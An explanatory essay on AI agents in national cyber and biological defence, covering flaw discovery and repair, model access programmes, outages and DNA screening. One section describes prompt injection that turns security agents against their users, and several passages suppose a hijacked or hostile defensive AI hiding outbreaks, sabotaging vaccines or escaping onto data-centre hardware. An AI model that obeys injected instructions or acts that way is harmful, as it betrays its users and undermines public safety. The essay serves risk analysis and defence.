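Governments have come closer to letting AI agents act without human approval in cyber defence than in any other field. Their plans would put these agents into power companies, hospitals and government departments.

### What governments and companies are building

In July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, set out its design for Cyber Shield. As The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes it, "red" agents would probe networks for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them in real time. The organisations that own the networks would control the agents. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six things the system needs:

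- agents reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems
- a secure way for agents to cooperate, whether they work for one organisation or run national operations
- automatic discovery and mitigation of flaws
- sharing between organisations, so that an agent in one can contain a threat first seen in another
- automatic scans of important British internet addresses
- automatic responses across the whole country, such as blocking a malicious web domain

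Automatic scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC says that some of the functions need significant research. Its July plan gave no timeline, although GCHQ's director had said in May that the system would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. By November it was officially a five-year programme. *NCSC Annual Review*, by the technology trade association techUK, explains that the NCSC will provide the core platform and data while companies build the defensive tools.

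Security practitioners like the idea but doubt it will work as described. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching will keep defence well below machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that many breaches come from weak passwords and misconfigured systems, which an agent looking for technical flaws might never flag. If they are right, Cyber Shield will at first be less useful and less dangerous than the plan suggests, because its agents will see too little of the networks to do much good or harm.

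The American plan is shorter and more aggressive than the British one. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026, the White House promises to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defence and disruption", as quoted by Cyber Daily. Disruption here means interfering with the attackers' own systems, which goes further than anything in the published British design.

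AI companies have given their strongest cyber models to selected defenders before releasing them to the public, or instead of doing so. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to large companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that similar abilities will soon spread to people who won't use them safely, so defenders need a head start. In October the company replaced this arrangement with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted level is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and that Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together.

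OpenAI has taken a similar approach. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to loosen the safeguards for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

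Restricted release keeps the models away from most criminals, but it makes other countries' defences depend on a few American companies. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how Britain can reduce that dependence. If a British power company's defensive agents run on a model whose supplier vets users with the US government, the company could lose that defence because of a decision made in another country.

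### Many flaws found, few repaired

These programmes have found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them. According to CNA, Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and the company's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of these were rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches have been released so far and that the data come from only 33 organisations. If each patch repairs one flaw, about 7% of the flaws have been repaired, but the true share could be higher because one patch can repair several.

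The figures look much worse for open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public record. On 2 November it listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added about 215 possible flaws a day, while a new fix appeared about every four days.

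| Who searched | Flaws reported | Repairs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and 33 partner organisations, April to October 2026 | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches |
| Anthropic alone, in open-source software, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 possible flaws, mostly unchecked | 217 |
| Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview on version 150 of its Firefox browser | 271 | 271 |
| Two British government pilots, to October 2026 | Over 1,000 potential flaws | Over 1,000 |

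The Mozilla figures come from Anthropic's May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the British ones from WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Both cases involve an owner repairing its own software. In another example from Anthropic, business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Outsiders who find a flaw, by contrast, have to persuade a maintainer that it is real and then wait. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

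The maintainers have a point, because the reports vary in quality. Outside reviewers had checked 1,900 of the possible flaws Anthropic had found by May and confirmed 90.8%, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) warns that those 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Mythos had rated eight published flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports, and 19 weren't security flaws.

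The failure is also somewhat smaller than the record suggests. Garrity himself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice the number the company lists as fixed, and Anthropic says its list probably misses repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Most of the 37,966 candidates are not yet ready for a patch, because a person still has to check whether they are real.

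### The race between repair and exploitation

A list of flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the owner, so the speed of repair matters. Typically, an AI reports a possible flaw, a person confirms it, and the maintainer writes and publishes a patch. Each machine remains exposed until its user installs the patch. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new, so a user who installs it late may be in more danger after publication than before. The usual convention is therefore to keep the details of a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

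AI has sped up both patching and exploiting software flaws, but not equally. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned one known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000. In a larger test on crashes that researchers had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 72.4% of attempts, while an earlier Claude model did so in less than 1%. Anthropic designed and ran the test without several protections that a real browser has, so the model would probably do worse against an ordinary user's machine.

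A long list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous mainly because other people might find them too. Of the 7,349 entries that Anthropic has made public, 1,654, more than a fifth, are marked as duplicates. Garrity explains the duplicates by saying that the longer a flaw waits, the more likely someone else is to find it. Some may have other causes, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often this happens. But if friendly researchers keep finding the same flaws, hostile ones with similar tools probably can too.

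Even a low rate of rediscovery is dangerous when the list of unrepaired flaws is long. Suppose the list contains 1,000 serious flaws and attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding any given one in a month. The chance that they find at least one that month is 1 − (0.999)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving the list to 500 would reduce the chance to 39%. Attackers could also steal the list, which would give them every flaw on it.

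The best public evidence of AI's ability to exploit security flaws comes from AISI's simulated networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* compares two of these networks, The Last Ones and the newer Zero Energy. The Last Ones, on which AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. Two models breached it, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third of the time and cost less than half as much.

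Besides having no security team, Zero Energy lacked the cloud services, real users and accumulated old software that most companies have, and it used security updates from before September 2026. Not all of these simplifications make the models look more capable. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks that bigger budgets or a human helper could improve the models' results further.

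The expected rise in real-world AI-assisted attacks did not appear over the summer, but it has now begun. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a significant increase in these attacks since September, some of which knocked services offline or broke into systems. The attackers used agent software designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems, and often ran it on cheap open models.

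But none of the flaws they exploited was new. Garrity likewise found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic. He thinks this suggests the flaws were never very dangerous. It could also mean that careful disclosure worked, since owners may have quietly repaired dangerous flaws before attackers could use them. Either way, there is little evidence so far that defensive searches have helped attackers, who are doing more of the damage with old flaws that people could have repaired long ago.

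### What owners can do that attackers cannot

The owners of a network have considerable advantages over attackers. They know what is connected to it, and they can read the source code of programs that attackers can only study from the outside. This second advantage is smaller for open-source programs, because attackers can read that code too. Owners can also take a vulnerable service off the internet while they wait for a patch, or disconnect an old machine that nobody can patch.

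The most valuable advantage is that repairs are permanent. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both.

Rediscovery becomes good news once the repairs are done. Imagine that an attacker's AI could find 100 flaws in a program and that the owner's AI has already found 80 of the same ones. If the owner repairs all 80, the attacker has 20 left. If the owner repairs 7% of them, roughly the share suggested by the figures for Anthropic and its partners, the attacker still has about 94. The search was just as good in both cases, so the next pound is probably better spent on repairing flaws than on finding more. (In a July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, only 11% said that more detection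 or scanning would be their next investment.)

Defenders may never run out of flaws to find. Mozilla found over ten times as many in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had two versions earlier with the previous model, so a stronger model evidently finds flaws that a weaker one misses. Defenders could keep finding more for as long as models improve, and programmers (or AIs) add new flaws whenever they write new code. An owner who gets a new model before attackers do can stay ahead, but only by searching again with each new model.

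Owners are also at a disadvantage because they have to keep the business running. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that attackers can use AI more freely because defenders risk breaking their own systems. A defender whose agent crashes a hospital's computers by mistake has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker may not care about such a crash. Chismon wants research into how to prove that automatic actions thought to be low-risk really are. Until such proof is possible, cautious owners will let agents advise far more often than they let them act.

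### Agents that outsiders can turn

Attackers may also try to hijack an agent that acts on a live network. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, showed that attackers could make popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI act against users who had asked them to check whether outside software was safe.

Its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, conclude that developers can't fix this weakness in the model itself. They argue that current language models, because of how they work, cannot distinguish the data they read from the instructions they should follow. They also expect human approval to help less than people hope, since someone who has approved hundreds of requests under time pressure tends to approve the next one. They advise keeping AI agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure altogether.

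The companies had accepted part of this before AI Now published. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that attacks of this type are unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared them with scams, which people reduce without eliminating. Its approach is to train models to resist known tricks and to surround them with other protections. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a reduced risk is acceptable, which depends on what the agent can access. Someone who lets an agent book a restaurant can tolerate an occasional failure, but an electricity company probably can't, because its attackers will keep trying until one attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts would be about 95%.

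This weakness is especially serious in cyber defence, because defenders constantly examine material that attackers wrote. In most other jobs, an operator could make an agent safer by giving it only trusted material, but a defensive agent can't investigate a suspicious email or program without reading it.

AI Now's advice still goes further than its evidence. The demonstration involved coding agents that could run programs on the user's machine. If an operator ran the same agent on a disposable computer with no stored passwords and no connection to anything important, an attacker who took control of it would gain very little. This arrangement suits a red agent that examines software before anyone installs it, but not a blue agent, which needs access to real systems to disconnect machines during an attack.

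Sharing warnings between organisations makes the problem larger. Under the Cyber Shield design, an agent in one organisation could help others contain a threat they haven't yet seen. If attackers captured one agent and used it to report a harmless payments domain as malicious, automatic blocking could cut the whole country off from that domain without the attackers having to break into any other organisation. The NCSC's plan requires the agents' cooperation to be secure, but a secure channel only proves which agent sent a warning, not that the warning is correct.

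### One update and 8.5 million machines

A widely installed defence can also cause enormous damage without an attacker or a misaligned AI. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a security program with deep access to the computers it protects. Windows machines that received the update crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

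The cause was a small error. Part of the program was written to read 21 pieces of information but received only 20, and the machine crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had approved the update. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to go from computer to computer and delete the faulty file by hand.

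CrowdStrike's Falcon security software needed deep access to computers so that attackers couldn't switch it off, and rapid updates to keep up with new attacks. A defensive AI would need both for the same reasons. In Falcon's case, they also allowed one mistake to disable many machines quickly.

The standard remedy is to release an update in stages, which CrowdStrike promised to do after the crashes. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and waited to see the result, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But waiting leaves the other 99% unprotected for longer. During a fast attack, the operator of a national cyber defence would be under pressure to skip the stages, and a defending AI with authority over the release could skip them within seconds.

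Cyber Shield's design offers some protection because each organisation would control its own agents and different companies would build the tools, so one bad instruction would not necessarily reach everyone. The planned automatic responses at national scale lack this protection because they are meant to reach everyone at once. Blocking a domain is easy to reverse, unlike an update that prevents computers from starting. A government could reduce the risk considerably by reserving the national controls for actions it can undo remotely.

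The danger of a faulty change crashing computers comes from the system that delivers changes, whether an AI or a person wrote them. AI that only searches for flaws doesn't create this danger, because a missed flaw doesn't crash a computer, even if several companies miss the same one. That could happen to Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, which were all among the first partners to use Mythos Preview.

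### How defence becomes attack

A security team that detects an attack can block it at the edge of its own network. It can also help the police seize the servers behind the attack, or break into those servers itself. A government can go further and enter a rival's networks in peacetime so it can stop the next attack at its source. People describe all of these as defence, and each is a fairly small step from the one before.

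The American strategy may encourage such steps. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the administration wants to "unleash" private companies by giving them incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. This could mean hacking back, in which a victim breaks into the attacker's computers. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that hacking back may break cybercrime laws and invite further attacks.

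The firm also offers a milder reading. Technology companies already help the US Justice Department take down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and the strategy may simply call for more of this. The previous strategy, from 2023, also called for disruption campaigns, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the new strategy's six parts mirrors earlier policy. So there is little evidence that the United States has changed its aims. The larger change is the plan to use AI agents to scale up disruption. When the Justice Department takes down a botnet, people choose the target and check that they have the legal authority to act. If agents propose thousands of targets a day, officials won't have time to review most of them and will have to either reject or approve them unread.

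Defensive programmes also produce attack tools. A red agent attacks its owner's systems on the owner's behalf, and it is useful only if its attacks would succeed. If Cyber Shield's red agents work, the programme will accumulate a tested set of ways to break into British power, water and health systems. Anyone who stole the agents and their results would save months of work. The attackers the NCSC has observed since September have already done something similar on a smaller scale by adopting agent software meant for penetration testing.

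Armed forces can give their own defensive agents a different goal and direct them at a foreign network. A general might sincerely call this defensive, because its purpose is to disable an enemy's attack before it starts, but the other country would only see that an agent had entered its power stations.

### Could any of this become a catastrophe?

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyber-weapons are technically feasible, and that geopolitics and the nature of cyberspace make them a catastrophic risk. Their paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, proposes defensive AI as a remedy, along with political agreements and keeping infrastructure able to run without computers.

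The NotPetya attack of 2017 is a partial precedent. Russian military hackers spread the program through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon escaped to companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. Unlike NotPetya, which was a fixed program that could not plan, an AI agent could look for new ways into computers when the old ones stopped working, which would make it harder to stop.

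Sceptics about cyberwar doubt that cyber-weapons can do what their owners want. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. A fast and destructive operation is likely to go wrong, while a controlled one takes a long time to prepare. He draws on Russia's operations against Ukraine, most of which achieved little of strategic value. AI may ease the trade-off, since Zero Energy fell in hours to models that had no prepared plan. Even if the trade-off holds, it is better evidence that cyber-weapons disappoint the states that use them than that everyone else is safe, because a weapon that escapes its owner's control may do more harm to the rest of the world than one that works as intended.

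A more reassuring objection is that computers are easier to disable than the services that depend on them. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A catastrophe would require a large country to lose electricity or water for weeks, probably through damage to equipment that takes months to replace. No cyberattack or faulty update has caused an outage on that scale. The goal in Zero Energy was a Windows administrator's password. Getting from there to weeks without electricity would take many more steps, and each would give staff another chance to notice.

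An escaped agent would also need hardware that could run it. NotPetya ran on ordinary office computers, but the strongest AI models need expensive chips. Most of these chips are in data centres whose owners could find the agent and switch it off. This protection will weaken as smaller models improve.

The evidence therefore supports premise 3, that a defender's skill and access would suffice for a catastrophe, only for some kinds of cyber defence. An AI that searches code for flaws falls well short, even if its list of flaws leaks. A privileged system like Falcon can cause billions of dollars of damage in an hour, but so far people have been able to repair that damage within days or weeks. The premise is most plausible for agents that control physical equipment at many utilities at once, and for military agents built to break such equipment. If either kind failed during a war, repair crews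 might be unable to travel and governments might mistake an accident for an enemy attack. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether the utilities still employed people who could run the equipment by hand. A company that has just bought an autonomous defender may be tempted to cut those jobs to save money.

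## AI for biological defence

A defensive AI can damage a computer network by itself because the systems it needs are already connected to the network. A biological attack requires growing and releasing a pathogen, so a hostile AI would need human helpers or an unusually well-equipped automated laboratory. Most of the danger in biological defence therefore comes from the information the AI holds and who else can use it.

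Biological defences differ widely in how much dangerous knowledge they require. Air filters require none, whereas preparing a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet means working out what that pathogen might be like. Detecting outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA fall in between.

### Cleaning the air

Passive biological protection removes or kills germs before they reach anyone. Filters and masks trap the particles that carry germs, and germicidal light damages the germs' genetic material. One form, far-UVC, barely penetrates skin, so it is probably safe to use in occupied rooms, although researchers are still studying its long-term effects and the ozone it produces.

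Engineers often estimate indoor infection with the Wells–Riley equation, which gives the chance that a person in a shared room becomes infected:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

Here I is the number of infectious people, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is the breathing rate, t is the time spent in the room and Q is the flow of clean air. If P is 30%, doubling the flow of clean air cuts P to about 16%, and increasing it sixfold cuts P to about 6%. The germ affects P only through q, so clean air can reduce the risk before anyone has identified the germ.

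AI adds fairly little to cleaning indoor air. It can model airflow, suggest where to put germicidal lamps or search for cheaper filter materials. Hospitals filter the air in their riskier rooms, but few schools and offices have equipment sized to control infection. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for sizing such equipment, which is voluntary unless a local authority adopts it.

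Besides switching off the fans, a hostile controller might turn networked lamps up too high, which a fixed limit in the hardware would prevent.

### Looking for outbreaks

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as one from a patient, a sewer or the air of an airport, whereas an ordinary medical test looks for one disease. Most of this material belongs to harmless organisms, and AI can help by picking out fragments that look unfamiliar or that become more common every week.

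Parts of this system already exist. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list metagenomic testing in the National Health Service and a reporting system called the UK Biothreats Radar among the successes of the country's 2023 biological security strategy. The more ambitious AI tools are newer. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline.

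Whoever controls a detection system could hide an outbreak or invent one. If infections double every three days, hiding them for three weeks allows seven doublings, so the authorities would begin their response with 128 times as many cases. A false alarm could close airports and use up stockpiles of medicine. A second laboratory can guard against both at low cost by sequencing the same sample with different software. Wastewater monitoring reveals little about any one person, but a system that tracked individuals' health would give its operators considerable power over them.

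Detection requires some knowledge of what dangerous organisms look like, but much of the work is noticing change. An unknown genetic sequence whose concentration in sewage doubles every few days is worrying even if no model can predict what it does.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to compare each order with known pathogens and toxins. This check can fail because AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same.

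Microsoft scientists tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through screening programs. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. In an early experiment on one toxin, most of the redesigned versions might have escaped detection, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

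The team then spent ten months working discreetly with screening companies on a fix, which they distributed to DNA suppliers worldwide. Afterwards the programs missed about 3% of variants. That figure probably covers only the variants more likely to keep their original function, since the paper claims the improvement for those. The miss rate across all 76,000 may be higher. Nobody made any of the proteins, so we don't know how many would have been harmful.

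Testing a screening system produces a record of what it misses, which could help somebody evade it. The team therefore withheld its most sensitive data and methods from general publication. Researchers who want them have to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks who they are and what they intend to do. Software companies handle unrepaired flaws in a similar way, but here far fewer people need to be persuaded to make repairs, because a handful of screening programs serve much of the industry. Repairing one program can protect many suppliers at once.

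Attempts to produce malicious proteins seem to be extremely rare. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried. Nearly every alarm is therefore false. Suppose suppliers receive ten million orders a year, of which one is malicious, and the software wrongly flags one harmless order in a thousand. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. AI that can predict what a sequence does could reduce false alarms as well as misses.

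In November 2026 the White House replaced a weaker American framework for screening DNA orders with a policy that has penalties. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, will test the screening software and try to defeat it. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and individuals. Two bills in Congress could close this gap.

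Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread to other countries because foreign suppliers want American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

A hostile party that controlled the screening software could approve a dangerous order, although the buyer would still need the skill to use the DNA. It could also learn what every customer is working on or block a vaccine maker's orders during an epidemic. Under the American policy, it could also block jobs on benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, because these machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Several independent screeners would be safer than one, provided that a laboratory can appeal when one of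 them refuses.

### Vaccines, drugs and knowledge of future threats

AI shows the most promise in designing vaccines and drugs, which is also the defensive work that requires the most dangerous knowledge. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in an experiment described in the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The system tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. In August 2026, scientists from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. This work could lead to treatments for bacterial disease.

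Governments and companies are paying for more of this work. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing and access to their models. The lab will first work on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Google DeepMind has begun a similar "bioresilience" programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and says it has built more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. These are mostly research programmes, so they don't yet provide a stock of vaccines for the next pandemic.

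The dual-use problem is older than AI. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. AI extends the problem to predictive models. A vaccine has to keep working as the virus changes, so its designers want a model that predicts which changes the vaccine must withstand. Such a model also contains information about which changes would be dangerous. Designers can't avoid this by making the model less accurate, because then the vaccine might fail.

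A leaked prediction about a virus could also stay dangerous for much longer than a leaked software flaw. Developers can often fix software within weeks and send the fix to every machine. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and factories then had to make billions of doses. An attacker who learned of the threat on the first day would have had most of a year before a vaccine was available.

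Predicting entirely new threats is the riskiest kind of biological defence, because a defender's model may describe a pathogen that nobody else would have thought of and so give attackers the idea. Research on a pathogen that is already circulating tells an attacker relatively little and helps patients immediately. Predicting a new threat can still be worthwhile when attackers are likely to think of it soon anyway, but defenders can rarely be sure of that.

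AI companies try to keep the dangerous part of this knowledge from the public, which also hinders defenders. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. In August it cut blocked queries by about 85%, but the filters still send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic says this makes Fable unusable for professional drug development. Vaccine designers therefore need special access, and anyone who controls or steals that access can use the model without its main protection.

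A hostile AI inside a vaccine programme could also sabotage the vaccine. Clinical trials would probably catch a harmful or ineffective vaccine, but the programme would lose months, which might be too long a delay during an epidemic.

### The people in the laboratories

Biological defence also needs staff, some of whom handle live pathogens. The UK government is spending £1 billion on a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which should improve its response to outbreaks. The new AI programmes will also need laboratories to test their models' predictions. More laboratories mean more staff with access to pathogens and more places where one could escape.

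For years, the US Defense Department accidentally shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and abroad that were expecting dead bacteria, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. The spores infected 22 people and killed five, and another 32,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, according to Hindustan Times. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the link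 to a flask in Ivins's laboratory was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. If the FBI was right, the spores and the skill used in the attack came from a programme meant to protect Americans from anthrax.

A small risk per person adds up across a large programme. If each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year is about 1% with 1,000 people and 9.5% with 10,000. These numbers are invented, and good supervision would lower the risk. But a government that gives ten times as many people access needs to make each person roughly ten times less likely to misuse it to keep the overall risk the same.

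A scientist's intentions are also hard to judge from the work alone. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said nobody could determine from the five published examples whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies in *Anthropic Park 2* that people doing innocent research would not have hidden their identities and tried to get around the safeguards. He has a point about those five cases, but someone with legitimate access may not need to hide. According to the FBI, the sender of the anthrax letters had such access through his job.

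### Is AI skill in biology dangerous yet?

The best experiment on beginners found that language models had little effect on their performance in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

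Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range rules out a tenfold improvement on such tasks but is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

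The models' advice was part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and reached a similar conclusion. They also found that 2026 models gave correct advice where a 2025 model had failed. Newer models should therefore help novices more if bad advice held them back, but much less if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. Repeating the trial with 2026 models could test this, but no such repeat appears to have been published.

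AI companies divide the risk into levels according to whom a model could help. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was weak at coming up with open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, but it could probably help a well-resourced expert team develop a new weapon faster and with a materially better chance of success. Anthropic also acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's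 unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing it. In September Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's evidence is weaker than the trial's in some respects. One of its main tests used five teams of three people, who planned on paper, and the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Anthropic also sells the model, but its incentives are mixed because finding the model dangerous advertises its power and also obliges the company to block customers.

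Other results also suggest that AI assistants have broad knowledge but poor judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. However, their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may not last long.

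The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because the trial studied beginners and the statement is mainly about well-funded experts. A beginner with a 2025 model was probably not much more dangerous than a beginner with a search engine. An expert team with an unfiltered 2026 model is a more serious worry, and a biodefence programme is one of the few places that bring together such experts, their equipment and such models. The AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will get trusted access to the companies' most capable relevant models. Nobody has shown that this combination has caused harm, but the usual reassurance that amateurs can't make a virus doesn't apply to trained virologists.

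### How far can clean air go?

One reply is that biology, more than most fields, has defences that need no dangerous knowledge. Engineers can improve an air filter without working out how to make a virus more dangerous, and publishing the filter's design doesn't help an attacker make such a virus. Premise 1, that defence needs a powerful defending AI, is therefore much weaker for airborne disease than for an attack on a computer network.

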